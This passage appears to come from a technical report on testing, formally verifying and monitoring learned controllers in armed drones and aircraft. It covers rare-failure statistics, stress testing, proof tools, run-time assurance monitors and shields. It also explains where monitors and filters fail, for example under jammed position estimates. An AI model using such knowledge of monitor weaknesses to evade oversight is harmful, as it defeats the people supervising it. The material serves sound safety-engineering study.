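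Finally, the rule of three assumes that nobody is trying to make the drone fail. An enemy can stage a misleading scene, and no number of random trials measures how hard such a scene is to find. Redwood Research measured how long a motivated person needed to produce a failure in its story classifier, which is closer to what an army needs to know. That time doesn't convert into a failure rate, because the rate also depends on how many people are looking and how quickly they share what they find.

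### Finding rare failures faster

Butler and Finelli note that testing can in theory demonstrate very high reliability in a reasonable time if a system makes few decisions in use and a computer can test it quickly. If a recogniser makes one decision per attack and each simulated decision takes a tenth of a second, 3 million decisions take about three and a half days. Fast simulation helps much less with a flight controller that sends hundreds of commands a second, because one trial has to cover a whole flight. In both cases, each kind of scene must appear in the simulation as often as it would in war, and something must check every answer.

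*Importance sampling* reduces the number of trials by staging dangerous scenes more often than they really occur and then correcting for it. Each trial gets a weight:

weight = chance of the scene in real use / chance of the scene in the test

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed trials, divided by the total number of trials.

Suppose a drone encounters trucks and buses parked together in low sun on one flight in 10,000. It strikes the wrong vehicle on one in 100 of those flights and never on any others, so its true failure rate is one in a million flights. The tester stages the scene in half of 20,000 simulated flights and sees about 100 wrongful strikes. Each strike is weighted by the scene's real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling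 would need about 100 million flights to produce as many strikes.

The estimate is reliable only if the tester has staged the scene that leads to wrongful strikes. Each of the 10,000 ordinary flights has a weight of about 2, so a single wrongful strike among them would raise the estimate a hundredfold. If there are none, the rule of three shows only that the failure rate on ordinary flights is below about three in 10,000, which is 300 times the rate the tester hopes to show. The weights also assume that the staged scene occurs in one flight in 10,000. If it occurs ten times as often, the disasters it causes will also be ten times as common as estimated.

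*Adaptive stress testing* searches for dangerous scenes, so the tester doesn't have to name them. A reinforcement learner controls the simulated surroundings of the system under test, including chance events, and is rewarded for runs that end in a failure and contain only likely events. The program compares runs by adding the logarithms of their events' probabilities, so an accident that needs two one-in-ten events scores higher than one that needs a single one-in-10,000 gust. The test produces a list of the most likely ways the system can fail.

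*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how researchers applied the method to ACAS X, software that warns pilots when aircraft come too close, while the American aviation authority was still developing it. They searched simulated encounters involving two or three aircraft for near mid-air collisions, and for cases that ACAS X handled worse than its predecessor, TCAS. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. In that study the learner chose the seeds for the simulator's random numbers instead of setting the pilots' or sensors' behaviour directly, so it could search a complicated simulator without anyone having to rewrite it.

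The researchers reported their findings to the ACAS X developers, which is probably the best use of the method. The method only needs to run the software, so it would work on a learned controller. But it produces examples of failure, not a failure rate, and if it finds none, the search may simply have been poor. How likely a failure appears also depends on how the simulator models pilots, sensors and aircraft.

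Feng and colleagues combined the two ideas in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023. They trained the simulated cars around a self-driving car to make dangerous moves at critical moments, then weighted the results to estimate the accident rate in normal traffic. They removed uneventful moments, which make up most of driving, from the training data because the learner gains nothing from them. They tested a real automated car on test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic, and reported that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. If the same speed-up applied to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, the required distance would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

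For driving, this method is a strong answer to the claim that testing takes centuries. Calculating its weights requires a good model of how people normally drive, which researchers can build from recordings of ordinary traffic. Nobody has equivalent recordings of how a future enemy will hide trucks, jam signals or disguise decoys, so a weapons tester could use the method to find failures but would have little basis for calculating the weights.

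Another approach extrapolates from failures that nearly happened. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) studied how often language models would produce specific harmful outputs. For each query, it used the probability that the model would produce the output, whether or not the model did. It then forecast how often queries in real use would exceed a given probability that no test query had exceeded. The forecasts were effective in every setting studied.

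A drone tester could do something similar with near misses. Suppose a recogniser's "army truck" score for a bus goes above 10 in one scene in 100, above 20 in one in 1,000, and above 30 in one in 10,000. If the pattern continues, it will go above 50 in one scene in a million. If a score of 50 triggers an attack, the tester can estimate the wrongful-strike rate from perhaps 100,000 scenes, without any strikes.

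The method's weakness is that it assumes the pattern continues. Jones and colleagues compared the Gumbel-tail method, which extrapolates from the tail of the scores, with one that fits a log-normal curve. The log-normal method moderately underestimated the most extreme scores, so it greatly underestimated how often dangerous queries would occur. An unrelated cause can also break the pattern. If a camera fault makes the score jump straight from 5 to 60, testers can't predict that jump from ordinary near misses.

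### What armies require and what flight tests have measured

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing and evaluation before fielding. The tests must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. If developers change the system after its initial operational tests, they must test it again, including with regression tests to check that the change has not damaged critical safety features. Under the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, each AI system should also have well-defined uses and be tested within them throughout its life.

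These rules address the right problems, since retraining and enemy adaptation are the most common reasons a count of failure-free trials becomes invalid. But the directive sets no number of trials for "sufficient confidence". One programme could comply after 300 test engagements without a failure and another after 300,000, though the first would have ruled out only failure rates above one in 100. Who weighs such results and what they may accept are questions for the fielding decision.

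Published tests include far fewer flights than any of these limits would require. The ten policies that Yun and colleagues trained for a simulated quadcopter flew 10,000 flights without exceeding their ceiling. That count alone supports a limit of about three violations per 10,000 flights in that simulator, although their mathematical argument supports a stronger claim. Tests on real aircraft are smaller still. The most reliable TU Delft racing network failed on five of 43 flights, or 12%, and its true failure rate could be as high as 23% at 95% confidence. The three failure-free flights after the team's accelerometer fix rule out only failure rates above 63%.

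## Proving what a trained network will not do

A test covers only the situations testers tried. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. For a neural network, the set might be every encounter with an intruding aircraft that is directly ahead and less than a kilometre away, and the property might be that the network never advises flying straight on. A program then searches for a proof. It may find one, find a *counterexample*, which is an input from the set that breaks the property, or run out of time before finding either.

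A proof shows that no input in the set can make the network violate the property, however rare the input is and however long an enemy searches, so there is no failure rate to estimate. The proof holds for every copy of the network, so a fleet can't fail together in that way. The hard parts are finding the proof and choosing a set and a property that make it worthwhile.

### A worked case

Take a tiny network with two inputs, x between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0 and 0.2. It has two hidden units, which compute intermediate values. Each applies the function ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

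a = ReLU(x − y)

b = ReLU(x + y − 0.5)

output = a − b

Suppose a positive output makes a drone turn away from an obstacle, so an engineer wants to prove that the output is always positive.

The method that needs the least computation, *interval bounds*, calculates the smallest and largest possible values at each step of the network. The value of x − y lies between 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, and so does a. The value of x + y − 0.5 lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so b lies between 0 and 0.3. The output therefore lies between 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 and 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. This range includes negative numbers, so the method has neither proved the property nor found a counterexample. The lower bound of −0.1 combines the smallest a, which needs x = 0.4, with the largest b, which needs x = 0.6, and x can't have both values at once.

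*Case splitting* removes the contradiction. The second unit is either inactive and outputs zero, or active and outputs its sum. If it is inactive, the network's output is a, which is at least 0.2. If it is active, the network's output is (x − y) − (x + y − 0.5) = 0.5 − 2y, which is at least 0.1 because y is at most 0.2. Every input falls into one of these cases, so the output is always positive. If the engineer had asked the program to prove that the output is always above 0.15, it would have returned a counterexample such as x = 0.5 and y = 0.2, where the output is 0.1.

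Each uncertain unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. The problem is also NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Practical tools have to avoid splitting the problem into most of these cases.

### Proofs about collision avoidance

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. The networks were an early prototype of ACAS Xu, collision-avoidance software for uncrewed aircraft. Developers had been storing the software's advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft computers. The 45 small networks could replace the table and take up less than three megabytes. They were trained to reproduce the table, not by trial and error, but a proof works the same way for networks trained by either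 method.

Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system then gives the advice with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had ended in failure, the rule of three would only show that the failure rate was below about one in 500,000 encounters.

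Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving sets of linear inequalities. It starts from values that may break some of the ReLU rules, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle all the others. The table shows seven of the ten properties that the team checked.

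| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Distant, slower intruder: "clear" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | Proved for 1, broken by 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
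| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large difference in height: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large difference in height after "weak left": only "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Broken | 11 hours |

The three remaining properties, each about a single network, also held. One of them took 50 hours.

The 35 networks that broke the second property were behaving acceptably, and the property was too strict. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may rate "clear" worst even when the intruder is far away. Engineers can misspecify a property just as they can misspecify a reward, although a counterexample gives them a specific case to examine.

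The counterexample to the last property exposed a real error in the network, whose advice for that input contradicted the table it was supposed to copy. Simulations had already shown this error, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove it. But retraining changes the network's weights, so the earlier proofs would not apply to the retrained network.

### What current tools can handle

Repeating the proofs is now much quicker. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. There are now 186 ACAS Xu problems, because the organisers check the first four properties on all 45 networks. Three tools each solved every problem within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. All 186 take at most six hours, so a team that retrains such a network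 could recheck it overnight.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Like most of the best tools, it combines a refined form of interval bounds with case splitting and runs on graphics processors.

Results for networks that process images were more mixed. The typical problem is to determine whether any small change to the pixels of a given image could change the network's answer. On two sets of photographs, with 200 problems each, the best tools solved 80% and 89%. On a simplified object detector, the closest of these networks to a drone's target recogniser, the best tool proved 66 of 72 properties, but the images were only 52 by 52 pixels. On networks that read traffic signs, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them. α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million adjustable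 numbers, so size alone does not prevent proof.

The sets of inputs can be extremely small. In one group of 100 problems, a robot's camera moves slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers that distance in less than a millionth of a second. Three tools solved 99 of the 100 problems.

Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, but it then makes more mistakes. One such network labelled 83.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly, and for 66.0% of the photographs the correct label was also provably stable when each pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 labelled only 57.2% correctly, and the correct label was provably stable for 35.5%. A recogniser that mislabels more than four in ten ordinary images would be useless in a weapon, even if all its correct labels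 were provably stable.

The proof tools also have bugs. The organisers marked 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. The second-placed tool had no such errors, although its makers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Rounding can also make a proof unreliable. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds every result, so an output very close to the limit can fall on either side of it depending on the hardware and software. Katz and colleagues measured their accumulated rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but said that this did not guarantee a correct answer. An engineer can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter property than the drone needs. A longer-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for tools to produce proofs that a separate program could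 check.

### From one decision to a whole flight

The ACAS Xu proofs are about single pieces of advice. They show that the network advises "strong right" when an intruder approaches from the left, but not that turning right avoids the collision. Katz and colleagues left that question to future work. To answer it, an engineer has to include the aircraft's motion in the proof, because each command changes what the controller will sense next.

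*Reachability analysis* uses the network and a model of the aircraft to bound where the aircraft could go. It starts with a set of possible states, such as every height between 1.9 and 2.1 metres combined with a range of speeds. It computes bounds on every command the network could give for those states, then uses the equations of motion to bound every state the aircraft could be in a tenth of a second later. The next round starts from this new set. If none of the sets touches a forbidden region, no flight that begins in the starting set can enter it within the time covered.

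The sets tend to grow, because each step includes some states that the drone could never reach. Suppose a drone is within 10 centimetres of its intended height. Ten times a second, a controller sets a vertical speed of minus twice the error, so a drone that is 10 centimetres too high descends at 20 centimetres per second and is eight centimetres too high a tenth of a second later. A crude analysis tracks only the ranges of the error and the speed, ±10 centimetres and ±20 centimetres per second, and ignores the link between them. It therefore includes a drone that is 10 centimetres too high and climbing at 20 centimetres per second, which widens the range of the next error to ±12 centimetres. After one second the true error is at most about one centimetre, while the computed bound is 62 centimetres. After five seconds the bound is about 910 metres.

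The cause is the same as in the two-unit network, where the bounds used two values of x at once. Better tools keep a formula for how the command depends on the state, which removes most of the error in simple cases. These formulas are still approximations, and their errors carry over from each step to the next. Engineers can also divide the starting set into pieces and analyse each separately, but halving the range of each of 12 variables produces 4,096 pieces.

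*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition for this kind of analysis. One problem is a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables, flown by a network with three hidden layers of 64 units, the same size as TU Delft's racing network. The drone starts up to 40 centimetres from the origin along each axis, moving at up to 40 centimetres per second along each, and must climb to between 0.94 and 1.06 metres and stay there. A tool called CORA proved in 33 seconds that the drone does this within the five seconds of flight covered. The report does not state how the controller was trained.

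CORA had mixed success with controllers trained by reinforcement learning. One controller steers a spacecraft towards another and must keep below a speed limit for 40 seconds. Simulated flights looked stable, but CORA gave no answer because the set of states it computed "explodes over time". This is not evidence that the controller is unsafe. CORA did prove that two controllers for a simple ground robot avoid an obstacle and reach their goal in six seconds. The proof took 412 seconds for the controller trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds for the one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. Developers who plan to verify a controller therefore have good reason to choose a training method that makes verification faster.

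Another method avoids the growing sets. Engineers construct a *certificate*, a function that marks some states as safe. They then prove that no marked state breaks the safety limit, and that the controller never takes the aircraft from a marked state to an unmarked one. The second proof covers a single step from every marked state, so it holds for flights of any length. In VNN-COMP 2026, three tools solved all 12 problems of this kind, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. The systems in these problems had two to six state variables, at most half as many as the quadcopter.

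### What the proof takes for granted

A proof about a flight holds only for the stated property, starting conditions and model of the aircraft. The quadcopter in the competition starts exactly level and not rotating, so the proof does not cover a drone that starts with a one-degree tilt. The model leaves out wind and air resistance and assumes that the network receives the drone's true position and speed. If the accelerometer failed as it did on the TU Delft drone, the drone would hit the ground even though the proof, which assumes perfect readings, was mathematically correct.

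Engineers can relax such assumptions by, for example, treating the wind as any force up to a stated limit. This makes the proof more useful but widens the sets at every step. One of the competition's vehicle problems includes a disturbance of at most 0.0001 in the vehicle's acceleration. In another problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart, CORA succeeded only after its developers cut the range of each of the four starting variables to 40% of its original size, leaving less than 3% of the original combinations.

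Proofs also depend on assumptions about people. VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system in the same competition, tells a pilot to climb or descend. In the test problem, the aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder, already descending, and must keep more than 100 feet of vertical separation for ten seconds. For an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA proved that the aircraft keeps this separation if the pilot always responds with the middle one of the accelerations the model allows. With the same networks, CORA found a violation when the pilot responded in the least helpful way allowed.

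### Specifying what a camera sees

All the properties of flight described so far are statements about numbers. "The drone stays at least 50 metres from the other aircraft" means that a distance, calculated from two positions, is at least 50. No comparable formula exists for "the drone never attacks a civilian". The input is a camera image, and even a small colour image of 52 by 52 pixels consists of 8,112 numbers. To verify the rule, an engineer would have to state which combinations of those numbers show a civilian.

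A proof about all civilians needs a general rule for recognising them. Nobody can write that rule, which is why developers train recognisers on labelled examples.

Some of the necessary facts may not be in the image. A farmer and a soldier out of uniform can look identical from 100 metres up, and the difference may lie in what they were doing an hour earlier. Someone with raised arms may be surrendering or signalling to other soldiers, and someone too badly wounded to fight may make no gesture.

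Engineers can prove that a recogniser's answer is stable near an example. Given one photograph of a bus, they can try to show that no pixel change below some limit turns "bus" into "army truck". This is useful against sensor noise and an enemy who can alter the image only slightly. The proof does not cover the same bus from another angle, or a different bus. A developer who proves stability around 10,000 photographs still needs those photographs to include the scenes that matter.

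A second network can describe a larger set of images. In one group of problems in VNN-COMP 2026, a *generator* network produces camera pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance. A proof then covers every setting of the generator's five inputs, so nobody has to define the set in pixels. The best tools solved 20 of the 21 problems, proving eight and finding counterexamples to 12. But a proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and because the generator learned from examples, a real camera may capture things that it never produces.

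### Proofs that assume a limited camera error

Researchers who verify vision-based systems can partly address this problem by leaving the image out of the proof and assuming a limit on how wrong the camera's software can be (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues have surveyed the field). Suppose a drone that navigates by camera must not enter a town, and engineers assume that its position estimate is never more than five metres off. At every step, the reachability analysis then covers every estimate within five metres of the true position. If the drone stays out of the town in every case, the engineers have proved that it will stay out as long as the assumption holds. Some researchers call such an assumption a *perception contract*. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) cites case studies of such contracts for automatic landing.

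Testers must then check whether the error stays below five metres, which takes as many flights as testing any other claim about a rare event. These tests are much less dangerous, however, because an unarmed drone can fly them over empty ground. An accurate reference system on board lets testers measure the error on each flight instead of recording only a pass or fail, so they can see when it is approaching the limit. In use, haze or an enemy's decoys could still push the error past five metres, and the proof would no longer apply.

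This approach suits errors that have a size, such as those in position, distance or speed. It helps little when a recogniser mislabels a bus as an army truck, because that error has no size to limit. For a single strike, the only useful limit would be no labelling errors at all. An engineer can prove that the drone attacks only army trucks by assuming that the labels are correct, but the proof then leaves open whether they are.

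## Limiting the controller while it flies

An engineer who can't prove what a network will do can still limit how the aircraft responds to its commands. In *run-time assurance*, the learned controller normally flies the aircraft while a short, trusted program called the monitor keeps checking whether the aircraft could still recover if something went wrong. Just before recovery becomes impossible, a switch hands control to a simple backup, which might only level the wings and climb.

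Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain that the safety guarantee comes from the monitor and the backup, whatever the main controller does. Engineers can therefore retrain the network without repeating the safety proof, although retraining would invalidate a count of failure-free tests or a proof about the network itself. They also warn that the extra parts can fail or give an attacker a way in, and that designers should use a simple controller instead if it can meet the requirements.

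The idea is older than modern neural networks. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it to a 1998 paper by Seto and others, which called it the *Simplex architecture*. In 2001 Lui Sha applied it to aircraft and summed it up as using "simplicity to control complexity". The standards organisation ASTM published a standard for uncrewed aircraft in 2017 and revised it in 2021. According to the revised version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, the method offers a way to accept functions that manufacturers have struggled to certify by traditional means. One of the standard's worked examples is a machine-learning autopilot.

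The standard requires the monitor, switch and backup to meet the same level of assurance that the learned function would have needed on its own. It also requires a monitor that can detect the learned function's misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe in every condition where the function may operate. If either is missing for some condition, the designer must add it or prohibit flight in that condition.

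### When to switch

The monitor has to keep the aircraft in states from which the backup can still prevent an accident, because waiting until the aircraft breaks a limit is too late. This rules out some states in which no limit has yet been broken. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer stop in time. For a vehicle that can brake at a rate a, the highest safe speed at distance d from an obstacle is √(2ad). A drone that can brake at 5 m/s² may approach at 20 m/s from 40 metres away, but at only 10 m/s from 10 metres.

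Engineers can calculate the safe states before the flight when the motion is simple, but they often can't for complicated aircraft, so the monitor simulates the backup controller instead. Before passing on each command, the monitor predicts where it would take the aircraft and whether the backup could get from there to a state it can hold, such as a hover or a circling pattern. If the backup couldn't, the aircraft follows the last recovery plan that passed this check. An untrusted program can propose the recovery plans as long as a trusted one checks them.

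The prediction depends on a model of the aircraft and becomes less accurate the further ahead it extends. Engineers can allow for known sources of error, such as wind, by checking a range of possible paths, but the system then switches earlier.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The best-known system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots. It compares the F-16's predicted recovery path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path is about to meet the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

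The US Air Force began fitting the system in September 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, presumably because the counts date from different times. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of such crashes.

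A comparable public count of false activations is hard to find, though the designers worried about them a great deal. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The requirements therefore put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. For example, the system stays inactive during landing and refuelling, and whenever a part it depends on has failed. Without that last rule, a faulty attitude sensor could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

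In 1995, researchers defined interference by having pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, they set the limit at 1.5 seconds before recovery becomes impossible. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so any later activation of the system counts as nuisance-free.

Auto GCAS is good evidence that a simple monitor can protect an aircraft from an unverifiable controller, since a human pilot can't be verified either. But its task suits the method unusually well, because the ground doesn't move and isn't disguised, the map is made in advance, and nearly every pilot wants to avoid hitting the ground.

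### A speed limit that shrinks with distance

Switching to a backup can be abrupt, and an aircraft near the limit may switch back and forth. A *control barrier function* allows a gentler correction. The engineer chooses a quantity h that is positive while the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit, then limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

Suppose a drone must stay inside a boundary. Let h be its distance from the boundary in metres, and k be 0.5 per second. The distance falls at the drone's speed towards the boundary, so the rule becomes:

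speed towards the boundary ≤ 0.5 × distance left

The drone can approach the boundary at up to 20 m/s when it is 40 metres away, and at up to 5 m/s when it is 10 metres away. If the learned controller commands 15 m/s towards the boundary at 10 metres, the filter reduces this to 5 m/s and does not change any sideways speed. A drone that always flies at the limit slows down as it approaches. If it starts 40 metres away, it is still about 27 centimetres inside the boundary after ten seconds, and in theory it never reaches it.

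The drone must also be able to brake hard enough to follow this rule, which at 20 m/s means braking at 10 m/s², about the acceleration of gravity. A loaded drone that can brake at no more than 5 m/s² could follow the rule only up to 10 m/s, so its designer would have to add a fixed speed limit or choose a smaller k.

Small navigation errors are manageable if their size is known. If the position estimate may be off by 3 metres, a drone that appears to be 10 metres from the boundary may be only 7 metres away, so the limit becomes 3.5 m/s. But if jamming has shifted the estimate by 50 metres, a drone that appears to be 40 metres inside the boundary may be 10 metres outside it. The filter would let it fly outwards at 20 m/s and stop it only when it was 50 metres past the boundary. A 50-metre margin would fix this case, but an enemy who can falsify the position could shift it further.

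Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory whose small robots run code that strangers submit over the internet. Filters of this type keep the robots from colliding, so the staff don't need to verify the submitted code. The laboratory tracks every robot with cameras, but a drone over a battlefield can't rely on that kind of tracking.

### Shields and what they can guarantee

A *shield* applies the same idea to separate choices, such as turning left or right. It blocks any action that could lead straight to a forbidden state or make reaching one unavoidable. For example, it stops a drone from entering a dead end too narrow to turn round in, as well as from hitting the wall at the end. If the model of the drone is right and outcomes are certain, the drone never reaches a forbidden state, and the shield never interferes with a controller that was already safe.

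Outcomes are rarely certain, though. A gust could in principle push almost any drone into a wall, so a shield that allowed no risk might block every action. Designers therefore have to permit a small probability of failure. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that no shield can then guarantee both that every controller stays within the permitted risk and that the shield never interferes with a safe controller.

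Suppose, for example, that a drone may crash on at most 1% of flights. Half its flights meet a headwind and half a tailwind, and in either wind it can take a shortcut with a 2% chance of crashing. A controller that takes the shortcut in only one of the two winds crashes on 1% of flights, which is allowed, but one that always takes it crashes on 2%. The shield observes only one wind on any given flight, so it can't determine whether the controller would also take the shortcut in the other. To guarantee the 1% limit, it must ban the shortcut in at least one wind, which interferes with a controller that takes the shortcut only in that wind and was already within the limit.

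Many existing probabilistic shields avoid the problem by comparing each action with the safest one available and blocking it only if it is much riskier. Heck and colleagues show that these shields guarantee nothing about the whole flight, because permitted risks can add up. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove a bound for a stricter kind that applies the same risk limit λ to every action. Over n steps, the chance of reaching a forbidden state is at most:

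1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

A drone that chooses an action ten times a second makes 12,000 choices in a twenty-minute flight. If λ is one in a million, the bound for the flight is about 1.2%. For the flight's bound to be one in a million, λ would have to be about one in 12 billion. The true risk may be far below the bound, but the shield alone can't establish that.

The proof also assumes that the shield always permits at least one action, but sometimes it blocks every action. Scarbro and colleagues suggest ending autonomous control when that happens, which is sensible if a person can take over in time.

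**An uncertain model.** The model's probabilities are usually estimated from data. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate a range for each probability and build the shield for the worst values in those ranges. The controller stays within its risk limit if the ranges contain the true values, which holds with a confidence the designer chooses. In their experiments, controllers with shields built on single best estimates could exceed the limit. Their shield also permits every policy that is safe for the uncertain model. This doesn't contradict Heck's result, because the controller must specify in advance how it divides its permitted risk among the possible outcomes. In the example, it would have to commit to taking all its risk in headwinds. A network trained without the shield doesn't specify this division.

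Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) learn the safe region from data in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*. Their guarantee covers a fixed number of steps and a region fixed before the data are used to check it. They say that if the system keeps enlarging the region by reusing the same data during operation, the method is practical but no longer certified.

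**Imperfect perception.** Scarbro and colleagues also account for perception errors. Their perception software gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and the shield permits only actions that are acceptable for all of them. In tests on a model of an aircraft that taxis by camera, the aircraft reached unsafe states less often with this shield than with one that assumed perfect perception. For a weapon, the equivalent would be to hold fire whenever the set of possible labels for a vehicle includes "bus".

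The method, called *conformal prediction*, uses labelled examples to make the answer sets large enough that the true answer is missing from no more than, say, 5% of them. To lower that limit to one in a million, engineers would need about a million labelled examples that resemble the scenes met in use. The limit also applies only to the average over all scenes, so it could hold even if the sets omitted "bus" every time a bus appeared in low sun.

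*Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids the need for matching examples by adjusting the safety margin during operation. The margin grows after each violation, and grows more if the violation was severe. This limits the average frequency and severity of violations over the long run, even when conditions change. The method suits a robot that brushes against obstacles, but in an armed drone the violation could be a wrongful strike, and the adjustment would come too late to prevent it.

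### Learned pilots in the X-62A

The most ambitious flights with learned controllers took place in the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified so that experimental software can fly it. The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. In the programme's simulated contest in August 2020, a reinforcement-learned agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

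Learned agents first flew the real aircraft in December 2022, using simulated weapons against simulated opponents. DARPA reported no major problems but some differences from the simulator. Over 21 flights up to September 2023, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

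Two safety pilots sat in the X-62A, ready to disconnect the software. DARPA said they never had to do so during the dogfights, but did not say who won. In May 2024 the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the aircraft during another practice fight. The Air Force has since extended this work to several ordinary F-16s in a project called VENOM, again with pilots on board.

These flights show that learned agents can fly a fighter aggressively near another aircraft without an accident, but 21 flights are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if no safety pilot had taken over during any of them, that would rule out only failure rates above about 13% per flight. The safety pilots also make the X-62A a poor precedent for a small armed drone, which has nobody on board to take over. The weapons were simulated, so the flights tested flying and tactics but not the decision to kill someone.

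### Why engagement is harder to guard than flight

Most run-time assurance protects the vehicle. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters for self-driving cars mainly prevent collisions and keep the car on the road, and proposes checking higher-level commands as well. An armed drone needs checks on higher-level commands even more, because it can fly without error and still hit the wrong vehicle.

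The ASTM standard, which concerns the behaviour of aircraft and was not written for weapons, requires a monitor and a backup in every condition. An attack drone often has a reasonable backup, which is to break off the attack, but it lacks a trusted monitor. A short program can check an altitude but can't determine from a picture whether the people in it are lawful targets. Engineers could use a second trained network as the monitor, but they would then need evidence that this network is reliable, just as they do for the controller.

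A second network that uses the same camera may fail when the first does. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that when learned models evaluate other software, their value as evidence depends on how independent they are. A heat sensor or radar would help more than another network using the same image, though neither can show whether a driver is a soldier.

The other obstacle is that a weapon's monitor has to act earlier. Auto GCAS can wait until the last 1.5 seconds because the aircraft can still pull up then. A bomb usually can't be called back after release, so the monitor has to catch a wrong target before then, when the vehicle is further away and harder to identify. Missile defence also lacks a safe backup, because holding fire may let a missile through.

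### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Even if no monitor can determine whether a label is right, a monitor might still detect that the scene is unlike anything in training, which is called *out-of-distribution detection*. The simplest method rejects an image when the recogniser's confidence is low. This misses many unfamiliar images because networks often assign high confidence to images unlike any in their training data.

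Liang, Li and Srikant measured how often a detector accepts unfamiliar images in a 2018 paper, using a network trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object. They set the detector to accept 95% of familiar images. At that setting, the simple method also accepted 34.7% of images from an unfamiliar collection, while their improved method, ODIN, accepted 4.3%. Results vary with the network and the test images. In a 2020 paper by Liu, Wang and colleagues, the simple method accepted an average of 51% of images across six unfamiliar collections, and their own method accepted 33%.

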